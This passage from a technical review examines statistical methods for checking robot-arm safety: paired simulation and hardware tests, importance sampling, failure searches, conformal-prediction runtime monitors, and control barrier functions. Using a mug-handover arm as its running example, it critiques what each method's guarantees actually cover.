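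Both simulators are equally accurate on average. Simulator A is useful because its failures mostly occur in the same cases as the real ones, so the differences $Y_i - f_i$ vary little. With plenty of simulated runs, pairing helps only if these differences vary less than the hardware scores themselves, which requires

$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_f}{2\sigma_Y}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and hardware scores, and $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_Y$ are their standard deviations. If both scores vary equally, the correlation has to exceed 0.5. A published claim that a simulator "matches" real success rates does not show whether it meets this condition.

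The main version of SureSim combines the simulated score and the scaled correction into one number per case and calculates a single interval for the average of those numbers. This makes better use of the same data than adding two intervals.

### What pairing saved on hardware

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a Franka Panda arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. One policy had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested how well it handled other objects. The other policy, π0, had learned to put seven kinds of object into a box. Rollouts earned 1 for completing the task and partial credit for progress, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp.

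A hardware run and a simulated run often give different results by chance, even from the same starting position. The team therefore used the same random seed for both and, for each hardware run, averaged 20 simulated runs from starting positions close to the real one. This makes the simulated score less noisy without using more hardware time.

| Policy and test positions | Correlation | Hardware trials saved |
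|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | None |

Each test used 60 paired evaluations. For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulated evaluations narrowed the 90 percent interval from 18.7 to 16.0 points. More simulation soon stops helping because the interval can't become much narrower than the uncertainty in the correction. In a check with π0, the main method came close to that limit within 5,000 extra simulated evaluations.

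The two π0 results differ only in whether the test included one difficult starting position. The simulator apparently predicted that this position was hard, but not which objects would be difficult at the easier positions. A developer therefore can't measure the correlation once and assume it holds for a narrower set of tasks.

The guarantee also assumes that the paired cases and the simulation-only cases come from the same distribution. In the experiments, the paired objects were the 120 physical items, while the extra simulated objects came from an online collection of more than 2,100 models. The team removed models with no counterpart among the real items, but this doesn't give the two sets the same distribution. The team says a large collection of real objects with matching 3D models would be ideal, but that none exists yet. The reported savings are good evidence that the method works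 in favourable conditions, but the stated confidence depends on how similar the two sets of objects are.

### Sampling dangerous cases more often

Even in simulation, ordinary random sampling is inefficient when failures are rare. Suppose that in 1 percent of the mug arm's handovers the person's hand is close to the table edge, where the gripper can trap it. In simulation, 2 percent of these handovers are harmful and all others are harmless. A random sample of 10,000 simulated handovers would then contain about two harmful ones, too few to estimate the rate precisely.

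Importance sampling draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and then gives each result a weight to undo the distortion. If $p(x)$ is the probability of case $x$ in the operating domain and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, the weight is $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$ and the estimated harm rate is

$$\hat p_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,H(x_i)$$

where $H(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful rollout, as before. A case that the test draws fifty times too often counts one-fiftieth as much, so the estimate is correct on average.

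For the mug arm, the developer could draw half of the test cases from the edge cases alone and half from the usual mix. Edge cases then make up 50.5 percent of the test instead of 1 percent, so each has a weight of about 0.0198, and every other case has a weight of 2. In 10,000 rollouts, the developer would see about 101 harmful events instead of two. Multiplying 101 by 0.0198 and dividing by 10,000 gives the same rate of 2 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 10 percent of that rate. Ordinary sampling would need about half a million rollouts for the same precision.

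Drawing half of the test from the usual mix protects against a wrong guess about where the danger lies. If the developer drew edge cases 99.9 percent of the time, each ordinary handover would have a weight of 990. A single unexpected harmful event among those would then raise the estimate by about 10 percentage points, and a test that happened to miss such events would look deceptively clean. If a share $\alpha$ of the test comes from the suspected danger zone and the rest from the usual mix, no weight can exceed

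$$W_{\max} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

which is 2 in the example.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this limit to turn the estimate into a guarantee. A viable initial set is a set of starting states from which a controlled system should meet its specification. Engineers often calculate such a set from a simplified model, so some of its states may lead to failure in a more detailed one. The method first searches for the region where failures occur and then samples it more heavily. With confidence $1-\beta$, the failure probability in the detailed model is at most

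$$\bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W_{\max}$$

where $\bar Z$ is the weighted estimate and $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. If the search located the failures well, $\hat V$ is small. The last term is the price of a guarantee that holds at any sample size.

The bound is loose in small tests. For the mug arm's 10,000 rollouts at 95 percent confidence, it is 0.20 percent, ten times the estimate, and the last term alone contributes 0.17 percent. Ordinary sampling with two harmful events would give a tighter Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.063 percent. The two methods give about the same bound at a million rollouts. Importance sampling can thus make an estimate far more precise without a comparable improvement in the bound.

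Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems, neither of them a manipulator. The first was a car braking behind another car. Its starting states were based on harder braking than the simulated car could manage, and its true failure rate was about 0.85 percent. The importance-sampling bound approached this rate much faster than the ordinary bound as the number of rollouts grew. The second system was a quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. Its true failure rate was about 1.37 percent, and after a million rollouts the bound was 1.38 percent with importance sampling and 1.43 percent without it. The gain was small partly because the search had missed some of the failures.

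He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used importance sampling on policies that rarely fail. They trained a small network to score how risky a situation is, and used the score to collect training data and choose test cases. In simulation, a four-legged Go2 robot walked over terrain with bumps and hollows. The estimated failure rate fell from 3.58 to 1.47 in 10,000 after training and an adjustment to the rule for switching between two policies. Each estimate used about 120,000 rollouts. With that many rollouts, ordinary sampling would have produced about 43 failures of the original policy, whereas the risk-guided test produced at least 681.

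The terrain in this test changes at every step, so the weight of a rollout is the product of the weights of its steps. This product can become very large, and the software returns to ordinary sampling when it grows too large. Failures include getting stuck and running out of time as well as falls and collisions above 80 newtons, so the estimated failure rate is not a rate of harm.

The team also tested a physical arm that had to put a banana on a plate. From 50 weighted trials, they estimated that the failure rate fell from 11.2 to 3.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 1.3 to 6.6 percent for the improved system. The weights were so unequal that, for estimating an ordinary average, the 50 trials were only about as precise as 12 equally weighted ones. The intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the recorded trials to measure how much the estimate varies. Bootstrapping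 does not guarantee the stated confidence in a sample this small, and it can't account for types of failure absent from the recordings. Only the banana test applied importance sampling to an arm, because failures in the team's simulated manipulation tasks were common enough to count directly.

### Searching for failures

A search for failures also concentrates on difficult cases, but it doesn't reweight the results to reflect how often those cases occur. It is therefore useful for finding the ways a robot fails but not for estimating its failure rate.

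ROBOGATE searched in two stages. In the first, a scripted controller attempted to pick and place objects in 20,000 simulated trials, half with a Franka Panda and half with another arm. The trials were spread evenly over conditions such as friction, object mass and errors in joint position. The second stage ran 10,000 more trials with the Franka in the conditions where it had succeeded 30 to 70 percent of the time.

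In the search, heavy, slippery objects caused the most trouble. According to the fitted formula, the Franka has an even chance of success with a 0.1-kilogram object when the friction coefficient is about 0.43. For a 1-kilogram object, the formula puts that coefficient at about 0.82, although the paper's text gives 0.62. At low friction the arm mostly failed by running out of time, but at high friction collisions became the most common failure. A developer who looked only at success rates might therefore choose grippier pads without checking for collisions, which makes the type of failure useful safety information.

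The combined success rate depends on how many trials of each kind were run, so it does not give a failure rate for the robot. The Franka succeeded in 33.3 percent of the evenly spread trials and 63.9 percent of the focused ones, and Kim reports 48.6 percent for the two together. With nine times as many focused trials and the same success rate in each group, the combined figure would have been about 61 percent. Even the 33.3 percent is an average over conditions that Kim chose, and conditions in a factory may be very different.

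The search also focuses on conditions where success and failure are about equally likely, which is sensible for mapping where a controller stops working. But if the mug arm hurts someone once in 10,000 handovers, it probably does so under conditions where it nearly always succeeds, and the second stage would not search those.

Other searches use a video world model, a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras will show if the robot takes a given series of actions. Developers can evaluate a policy by judging these predicted videos, without building a physics simulation. The same actions can lead to several plausible futures, and random noise at the start of the calculation determines which one the model produces. A few random samples will usually miss a rare spill or collision.

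*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for noise that produces a failure. The user describes the failure in words (for example, coffee beans spilling), and a vision-language model scores how well the predicted video matches the description. The software then adjusts the noise to raise the score. A second objective keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, because unusual noise can produce impossible videos.

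The team tested this on six manipulation tasks, using a world model that they had trained further on about 150 recordings per task. They took 100 action sequences that had led to real failures and checked whether the predicted videos also showed a failure. Steering the noise raised the share that did from 54 to 94 percent. This measure doesn't count false alarms, so a method that always predicted failure would score 100 percent. However, steering did not make sticky sweets spill from an open bag or coffee spill from a closed one. When they used the method to give risky demonstrations less weight in training, a policy's success rate rose from 39 to 71 percent.

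A world model can simulate only what it has learned. Researchers tried to steer a driving model that had not been trained on collisions into simulating one, and could not. An engineer who saw only that result might mistake the model's limitation for evidence that the car was safe.

A search that finds no failures can bound the failure rate only if we know how likely it was to find a failure that exists. That probability is known for random trials, which is why a run of random trials without a failure gives a bound. It is not known for a search guided by a neural network or by a person's idea of what is difficult. One way to get a bound is to use the search to choose where to sample and then apply importance sampling, as Dietrich and colleagues do. The bound still applies only to the simulator.

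### Force and injury

SureSim reduced hardware testing for grasping and placing. Pairing simulated and hardware trials is less useful for rare injuries, even with a better simulator, because a small set of hardware trials will probably contain none. If one handover in a thousand is harmful on hardware, 60 paired handovers will contain no harmful event 94 percent of the time. In that case, the pairs can't be used to check whether the simulator would have predicted one.

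More pairs do not remove the problem. The harm rate on hardware can't be higher than the simulated rate plus the rate of events that the simulator misses:

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + \Pr(\text{harm on hardware but not in the twin})$$

After 300 pairs without a missed event, the 95 percent upper bound on the last term is about 1 percent. If all 300 hardware handovers were harmless, they support a bound of 1 percent on their own, so even a million extra simulated handovers would not tighten it.

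Pairing could help more with measured force, because every pair supplies a force reading even when nothing goes wrong. Prediction-powered inference works for any score with fixed limits. If simulated peak forces rose and fell with the real ones, the developer could use fewer hardware handovers to estimate the average peak force, or the share of handovers above a modest limit that the arm would often exceed, such as 10 newtons. Neither estimate bounds the rate of rare, hard shoves without a further assumption about how the largest forces are distributed.

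Simulated forces may not follow real ones closely enough even for SureSim, which needs a correlation between individual pairs of simulated and real trials. Peng and colleagues did not measure that correlation, but they found that violation rates in simulation were almost uncorrelated with those on hardware, which is discouraging.

Errors in contact physics also affect importance sampling. If the simulated hand is half as stiff as a real one, the earlier spring formula gives only 25 newtons for a contact that reaches 35 on hardware. With a 30-newton limit, the simulation would count every real contact between 30 and 42 newtons as harmless. Importance sampling would precisely estimate the wrong rate, and might concentrate the test on the wrong cases.

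The video world models that Seo and colleagues used predict camera images, which may not show how hard a gripper is pressing. A gripper pressing a hand with 60 newtons can look much the same as one pressing with 10.

Simulation can still help developers choose better hardware tests. If a search suggests that hands near the table edge are in danger, the developer can stage those handovers with a dummy hand and a calibrated force sensor. He et al. warn that searching for failures can cause more collisions and dropped objects, and they ran their physical tests away from people.

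With a fixed number of trials, staging more dangerous cases tightens the bound on the harm rate in those cases but loosens the bound on the overall rate. If 300 randomly chosen handovers are all harmless, the bound on the overall rate is 1 percent, but only about three of them would be near the table edge, so the bound for edge cases is 63 percent. If the developer instead tests 150 edge cases and 150 ordinary ones, and all are harmless, the bound for edge cases falls to 2 percent. The overall bound rises to about 2 percent, because only half of the handovers now test the ordinary conditions that make up 99 percent of use.

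## Calibrated alarms: what conformal prediction guarantees at run time

Tests before deployment estimate how often the mug arm will harm someone, but they can't identify which handover is about to go wrong. A runtime monitor tries to detect an impending failure while the arm is moving. At each moment it computes a score from the camera images, the planned actions or the policy's internal signals, and a higher score means failure seems more likely. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the robot stops, backs away or asks a person for help.

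Many recent monitors set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a modest number of past scores to give a guarantee about the next one. The technique needs no model of the robot. Its guarantee holds however poor the score is, so the guarantee can't show that a monitor detects failures well.

### From exchangeability to a threshold

Suppose the developer records 50 successful handovers and notes the monitor's highest score in each. Conformal prediction assumes that these calibration scores and the highest score from the next successful handover are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent handovers under the same conditions meet this assumption.

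If the scores are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the 51. With $n$ calibration scores and the threshold at the $k$-th smallest, the chance of a false alarm is therefore

$$\Pr\left(S_{n+1} > S_{(k)}\right) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1}$$

To keep this at or below a chosen rate $\alpha$, the developer sets $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This version is called split conformal prediction because the rollouts that set the threshold are separate from those that trained the score.

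For 50 handovers and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, $51 \times 0.95 = 48.45$, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score. A new good handover then sets off an alarm only if its score ranks 50th or 51st among all 51 scores, a probability of 2 in 51, or 3.9 percent. Using the 48th smallest score would raise this to 3 in 51, or 5.9 percent, which is too high.

Fifty successful handovers are too few to guarantee a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Even if the threshold is the highest calibration score, the next successful handover has a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding it. With $n$ successful calibration rollouts, that chance is $1/(n+1)$, so a 1 percent rate requires at least 99 rollouts and a 5 percent rate at least 19. With fewer, the guarantee holds only if the threshold is infinite, which means the alarm never sounds.

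The 3.9 percent is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. Some sets contain low scores and produce a threshold that is too strict. If the handovers are independent, 28 percent of calibrations with 50 successes give a threshold whose long-run false-alarm rate is above 5 percent. A developer who wants 95 percent confidence in one particular threshold can claim only that its false-alarm rate is at most 9.1 percent, the same as the Clopper–Pearson bound for one event in 50 trials.

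Scores rise and fall during a normal rollout, for instance when the gripper first touches the mug, so many monitors use a threshold that changes with time. One group of successful rollouts supplies the average score $\mu_t$ and a typical spread $w_t$ at each time $t$. Each rollout $j$ in a second group then contributes its largest excess over the average:

$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s_{j,t}-\mu_t}{w_t}$$

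The developer ranks these values as before, picks the $k$-th smallest as $q$, and sets the threshold at $\mu_t + q\,w_t$. Because each rollout contributes a single number, the bound applies to the probability of a false alarm at any time during the rollout. If the developer instead allowed a 5 percent false-alarm rate at each of 200 moments, nearly every good handover could set off an alarm.

### What the bound leaves out

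A threshold calibrated on successes gives

$$\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{success}) \le \alpha$$

and puts no limit on $\Pr(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{failure})$, the rate of missed failures. A monitor that drew one random number per handover, with no connection to the robot, would still have a false-alarm rate of 3.9 percent after calibration on 50 successes. It would also miss 96 percent of failures.

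An alarm doesn't mean that a failure is 95 percent likely either. *SAFE* (2025), which describes a monitor for vision-language-action models, suggests that the user can declare a failure with "nominal confidence" $1-\alpha$ when a score leaves the band, but that doesn't follow from the guarantee. Suppose the mug arm fails in 20 of 1,000 handovers and the monitor detects 12 of those failures. At a false-alarm rate of 3.9 percent, the 980 good handovers produce about 38 alarms, so about one alarm in four is genuine.

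Most of these monitors count a rollout as a success if the robot completes the task, so the calibration set can include unsafe rollouts. If the mug arm often squeezes fingers while delivering the mug, high scores during those squeezes raise the threshold, and the monitor stops raising alarms for them. The developer should calibrate only on handovers that were successful and harmless.

The same calculation, applied to failed rollouts, bounds the probability of missing a failure. If the developer records 50 failures and sets the alarm to sound at or above their second-lowest score, the probability of missing the next failure is 2 in 51. But a 5 percent miss rate requires at least 19 recorded failures, and future failures must resemble them. Failures that would crush a person's hand would have to be staged with a dummy. The alarm might also stop half of all good handovers, because there is no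 guarantee that one threshold can keep both error rates low.

### How well the monitors detect failures

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIL-Detect, which learns its score from successful rollouts alone. Its most consistent score comes from a network trained to turn familiar observations into random noise. The score is the squared size of the network's output, which tends to be much larger for unfamiliar observations.

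The team tested the method on four simulated tasks and on two tasks for a two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. With the best score for each case, balanced accuracy averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on hardware. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that set off an alarm and the share of successes that did not. A monitor that never raised an alarm would get 50 percent. One that stayed silent in 95 percent of successes would reach 76 percent by detecting only 57 percent of failures. The averages are also somewhat optimistic because they use the best score for each case, and a developer would have to choose the score in advance.

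In five of the eight hardware calibrations, Xu and colleagues used only 12 to 18 successful runs to set the width of the band. That is too few to guarantee the 5 percent false-alarm rate they aimed for, which needs at least 19. With 12 runs, the lowest rate they could guarantee was 1 in 13, or 7.7 percent.

SAFE instead computes its score with a small network that reads the VLA's internal features and learns from both successful and failed rollouts of several tasks. SAFE reports the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, for which guessing gives 50 percent. Its two versions averaged 77 and 78 percent on simulated tasks they had not seen in training. On unseen tasks with a physical arm, no method exceeded 64 percent.

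Benchmarks can make failure detection look too easy. In the LIBERO simulator, a rollout ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed one runs to the time limit, so rollout length alone would perfectly separate failures from successes. SAFE avoids this by comparing all rollouts of a task at the same time step.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, present FIPER, a monitor that scores how unfamiliar the observations are and how scattered the policy's possible actions are. It raises an alarm only when both scores are high over a short period, because a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene, and its possible actions may scatter briefly even in a successful rollout. They report higher accuracy and earlier alarms than the methods they compared it with. Requiring both scores to be high reduces false alarms, but FIPER can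 then miss mistakes when the possible actions are consistent. For example, if the mug arm has learned from its demonstrators to press too hard, a harmful handover can look familiar and have consistent actions.

Newer monitors keep the same kind of guarantee. *SAFECAST* (2026), which studies alarms under changed conditions, and *FailureSpot* (2026), which aims to find when a failure begins, both set their thresholds from successful rollouts.

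Warning time is harder to judge than accuracy, but Xu and colleagues found that their fastest scores raised alarms, on average, before a successful rollout would have finished. This improves on STAC, an earlier method that compares successive action predictions. In one simulated task, successful rollouts take about 151 steps, but STAC needed an average of 352 to raise an alarm. A time-varying threshold reduced this to 119. STAC also samples 256 possible action sequences at each step, which took 1.45 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for FAIL-Detect's main score.

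But an alarm before the usual finishing time can still be too late to prevent harm. In Xu and colleagues' illustrated examples, FAIL-Detect raised the alarm as a part slipped from the gripper and as two arms dropped a hammer. The SAFE team marked by hand when a person would notice a failure or intervene, and found that some alarms might come earlier. In their hardware examples, however, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped. Alarms this late could prevent a pointless second attempt, but they wouldn't stop a mug of tea from falling.

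### Bounding an expected loss

Conformal risk control extends the same reasoning from false alarms to other kinds of loss. Let $L_i(\tau)$ be the loss in case $i$ when the threshold is $\tau$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss must never increase when the developer lowers the threshold, which makes the robot more cautious. The developer picks the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1\right) \le \varepsilon$$

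The extra 1 is the worst possible loss in the next case. A developer who knew the next loss could use it in place of the 1 and would get a threshold at least as high. At that threshold, the average loss over all $n+1$ cases would be at most $\varepsilon$. Exchangeability makes the next case no worse than the others on average, so its expected loss would also be at most $\varepsilon$. The threshold actually chosen is at least as cautious, so the bound holds for it too.

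For the mug arm, the loss could be the number of newtons by which the force exceeds 30, capped at 70 and divided by 70. An expected loss of 0.05 would then allow every handover to exceed the 30-newton limit by 3.5 newtons, or one in twenty to exceed it by 70 or more. A developer who cares about rare, hard shoves should therefore use a yes-or-no loss with a strict force limit.

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to policies that sample several possible actions and execute the one that a scoring program ranks highest. Sometimes every sampled action is bad, so BOKBO adds a learned predictor of force violations, and the robot abstains if the predicted risk of the top-ranked action is above a calibrated threshold. The loss is 1 if the robot executes an action that violates the force limit, and 0 otherwise, including when it abstains. With 375 calibration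 decisions and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the threshold can allow at most 17 executed violations among those decisions.

| Method, simulated tasks | Violations among executed actions | Share of decisions executed | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 8.6% | 100% | 68% |
| Ordinary threshold set on held-out data | 3.4% (range 2.0 to 14.3%) | 79% | 69% |
| BOKBO | 3.1% (range 1.8 to 6.1%) | 80% | 71% |

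Most of the improvement comes from the learned predictor, since an ordinary threshold without a guarantee does nearly as well on the median. The calibrated threshold mainly avoids the worst outcomes, as its narrower range shows. The violation rates also depend on force limits that Singh and colleagues set separately for each task, from 50 newtons for cream cheese to 260 for butter. With a uniform limit of 50 newtons, the violation rate before abstention would have been 45 percent. All the tests were in simulation.

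Singh and colleagues also report that their bound "holds" 86 percent of the time. They repeatedly divided the same recorded decisions at random into training, calibration and test sets, and in 86 percent of these divisions, at most 5 percent of the executed test actions were violations. The 86 percent is therefore neither the share of safe actions nor the confidence level of the bound. It comes from smaller runs, in which the median violation rate was 2.7 percent. In the larger runs that produced the 3.1 percent figure, the bound held in 94 percent of divisions.

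Some of the other 14 percent may be due to chance, because a bound on expected loss doesn't guarantee that every test set will stay below the limit. If the test sets in the smaller runs had 75 decisions, like the calibration sets, the robot executed about 58 of them, and three violations were enough to exceed 5 percent.

A more serious problem is that the threshold rule and the stated theorem concern different rates. The rule limits executed violations as a share of all decisions, including those in which the robot abstained. The theorem states the same limit for violations as a share of executed actions, which is a higher rate. If the robot executes 80 percent of decisions, a 5 percent limit on the first rate allows up to 6.25 percent on the second.

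The gap is much wider when the score is unrelated to violations. If 8.6 percent of actions are violations, the rule can then meet its limit by executing a little over half the actions at random, and 8.6 percent of those would still be violations. Singh and colleagues' own tests fit this explanation: with two scores that were almost unrelated to violations, the 5 percent limit among executed actions held in only 15 and 12 percent of divisions. The measured 3.1 percent is still good evidence that BOKBO helped in these simulations, but the proof supports a weaker claim than the one they make.

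The bound also covers only a single decision, not a whole rollout. If a handover involved 20 decisions, each with an independent 3.1 percent chance of a violation, 47 percent of handovers would include at least one. To bound harm per handover, the developer would have to calibrate on complete handovers.

### Averages, changed conditions and interventions

A conformal guarantee holds on average across the cases in the operating domain. If 1 percent of the mug arm's good handovers happen near the table edge, every one of them could set off a false alarm while the overall rate stayed below 5 percent. Likewise, a monitor calibrated on failures could miss every trapped finger if trapped fingers made up a small enough share of all failures.

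Separate thresholds for groups of cases can reduce this problem. With one threshold for all ten tasks, Singh and colleagues' 5 percent limit held in only 71 percent of divisions for the ketchup task. Separate thresholds raised the lowest figure for any task to 93 percent but reduced the share of decisions executed from 80 to 74 percent. Each group needs its own calibration data, with at least 19 cases for a 5 percent limit. Individual scenes can't have their own thresholds, because a mug and a hand are never in exactly the same positions twice. A guarantee for each scene would require assuming something about how similar scenes behave.

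Exchangeability fails when conditions change after calibration. On unseen tasks, SAFE's false-alarm rate exceeded the chosen limit in three of five benchmarks. FAIL-Detect still performed well when the researchers raised a simulated camera by 10 centimetres partway through a rollout. On hardware, they started one task with a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar spatula and another with a green towel instead of a white or grey one. With thresholds calibrated under the original conditions, some scores set off an alarm in nearly every successful rollout. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been justified, but the false-alarm bound still no longer held.

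A change can also let more violations through. BOKBO adds random noise to the policy's action to create alternatives. When Singh and colleagues increased this noise slightly beyond the calibrated range, 8.7 percent of executed actions were violations, and the 5 percent limit held in only 34 percent of divisions. A predictor trained on one VLA also transferred poorly to another. A developer who retrains the mug arm's policy should therefore recalibrate the monitor.

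The alarm also changes the data. When it stops a handover, nobody learns whether the handover would have succeeded, so the developer can't tell from deployment records which alarms were false. If the arm puts the mug down and tries again, the second attempt starts from a situation that may not appear in the calibration rollouts.

Recalibrating on deployment data can make this worse. Suppose the developer regularly replaces the calibration set with 50 recent successes that did not set off an alarm. The highest scores are missing from the new set, so the new threshold is lower. With each round, the monitor stops another 3.9 percent, on average, of the good handovers that the previous threshold allowed. After ten rounds, it would stop about a third of all good handovers, although the arm had not changed. To avoid this, the developer could let some handovers that set off an alarm continue with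 a dummy hand and include their scores in the calibration set.

### A safe response after the alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the robot has something safer to do and enough time to do it. Kim and colleagues list intervention triggered by uncertainty among the immature parts of the field. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) uses simulation to test the difference between detecting danger and finding a safe action. It mostly uses Fan and colleagues' safety rules.

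Bolla trained networks to predict whether a proposed action would break a rule. The networks that received the action as input correctly ranked a dangerous and a harmless case from the whole dataset 78 to 86 percent of the time. When comparing a safe and an unsafe action in the same situation, they were right only 55 to 56 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. A network that did not receive the action detected danger as well as the best of the others. The networks had apparently learned to recognise dangerous situations but not which action would be safe. Their training data included few situations with both safe and unsafe options, so better data might help.

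When π0.5's first action was unsafe, none of 64 sampled actions was safe in 43 percent of cases in one group of tasks and 44 percent in another. Sampling more actions from the policy helped little because they tended to share the same fault.

Simple prepared movements worked better. Bolla used an exact copy of the simulation to predict each action's outcome. If the policy's first choice was unsafe, the robot could choose another of the policy's actions. If none was safe, it made a prepared movement, lifting its gripper by about 2 centimetres, with or without a small move away from the nearest object. In the harder group of tasks, the full method raised the share of rollouts without a violation from 70.5 to 94.0 percent. The prepared movements alone came within 0.8 points of the full method's share in one group and 3.5 in the other. In the harder group, the full method lowered task success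 by 5 points, and the prepared movements alone lowered it by 7.

These results rely on perfect predictions that a physical robot doesn't have. The calculation was also too slow, taking 5 to 8 seconds on average when the first choice was unsafe, while the robot executes the actions from each decision in a quarter of a second.

Even a fast monitor can raise an alarm too late. If the mug arm moves at 0.15 metres per second and its monitor produces a new score every quarter of a second, the arm travels almost 4 centimetres between scores. It can hit a hand 3 centimetres away before the next score, and even after an alarm it needs time to brake. The developer should therefore measure how long before contact each alarm comes, and count an alarm as a missed failure if it leaves the arm too little time to stop.

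Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, specify what a robot should do when no proposed action passes their safety check. The robot first tries to stop safely, then to reverse to an earlier state, then to make a new plan, and finally it asks a person to take over. Their main safety measure is the share of collisions that the monitor fails to predict. They also require developers to report how often the robot resorts to each response, because a robot that constantly stops is of little use.

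Even stopping can be harmful. If the mug arm has pinned someone's fingers against the table, holding its position keeps them trapped, so the arm has to back away or release its joints instead. If it is carrying hot tea above a person's lap, releasing the joints could be worse than holding still. Zhong and colleagues' guarantees come from a separate safety filter and these responses, not from the learned score. The guarantees assume that engineers have verified the braking movement in advance for every state the robot may operate in, which requires a proof about the arm's motion.

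## Proofs about motion and contact

For the mug arm, a proof that braking works starts with a short calculation. Suppose the arm moves towards a person's hand at speed $v$, takes a time $t_d$ to react, and then brakes at a constant rate $a$. It travels $v\,t_d$ before it starts to slow down and $v^2/2a$ while braking. To stop before it touches the hand, it needs

$$v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le c$$

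where $c$ is the clearance, the distance left between the arm and the hand. With braking at 5 m/s² and a clearance of 5 centimetres, the highest safe speed is 0.71 metres per second if the arm reacts instantly. A delay of 50 milliseconds lowers it to 0.50. If the measured distance may also be 2 centimetres too large, the engineer can count on only 3 centimetres, and the limit falls to 0.35.

A safety filter can apply this limit to every command before it reaches the motors. The proof does not depend on the policy, so the arm stops in time even if the policy is badly trained or replaced by random numbers, as long as the figures for delay, braking and measurement error are right. Beaudin and colleagues demonstrated the principle by having a person deliberately steer an arm towards obstacles while their safeguard, X-Safe, corrected the commands.

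The calculation also assumes that the hand stays still. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) follows a safety standard in assuming that no part of a person approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second. An arm moving at 0.35 metres per second needs 0.12 seconds to react and stop, and a hand approaching at 1.6 metres per second covers 19 centimetres in that time. The arm would therefore need about 24 centimetres of clearance instead of 5. With only 5 centimetres, no speed limit on the arm is low enough, because the hand can cover 8 centimetres during the arm's reaction delay alone. A handover brings the hand close to the arm, so a proof for the mug arm has to allow contact and limit how hard it is.

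### Barrier functions

Control barrier functions extend the idea to motion in any direction and to other kinds of limit. A barrier function $h(x)$ assigns a number to each state $x$ of the robot and its surroundings. It is zero or positive in permitted states and negative in forbidden ones. The filter allows a command $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that command, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The barrier value may fall quickly while it is large, but it must fall more slowly as it nears zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. With $\alpha(h)=10h$, for example, $h$ always stays above $h(0)\,e^{-10t}$, which never reaches zero. A system that starts in the permitted set therefore remains there, a property called forward invariance.

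At each control step, the filter looks for the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Suppose $h$ is the mug arm's clearance and the arm can set its speed directly. The rule then limits its approach speed to ten times the clearance per second, which is 0.3 metres per second at 3 centimetres. If the policy commands 0.8 metres per second towards the hand and 0.3 sideways, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.3 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

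The difficult part is proving that a permitted command always exists. At 10 centimetres, the same rule allows an approach at 1 metre per second, but following it from there would require braking at 10 m/s², twice what the arm can do. A barrier that accounts for braking is

$$h = c - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Under full braking this value stays constant, so every permitted state has at least one permitted command. Without such a proof, a function is only a candidate barrier function. Beaudin and colleagues note that candidates provide no formal guarantee, whether designed by hand or learned from simulation.

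### AEGIS: a theorem and a collision rate

*VLSA*, the paper that criticised SafeVLA for treating safety as a soft objective, adds a barrier layer called AEGIS to an existing VLA without retraining it. The layer needs an obstacle's shape and position, which the VLA doesn't provide, so a vision-language model uses the instruction and a camera image to identify the single most critical obstacle. An object detector locates that obstacle in the image, and depth measurements turn it into a point cloud. The software then fits the smallest ellipsoid around the points and uses the distance between it and a fixed ellipsoid around the gripper as the barrier function. Solving the optimisation takes about a third of a millisecond per step.

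The paper's theorem states that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and each ellipsoid fully encloses its object. It covers one obstacle at a time and leaves out the rest of the arm. To remove stray points, the software discards the 20 percent of points farthest from the centre, so an ellipsoid might not fully enclose its object. For example, it could leave out the spout of a teapot.

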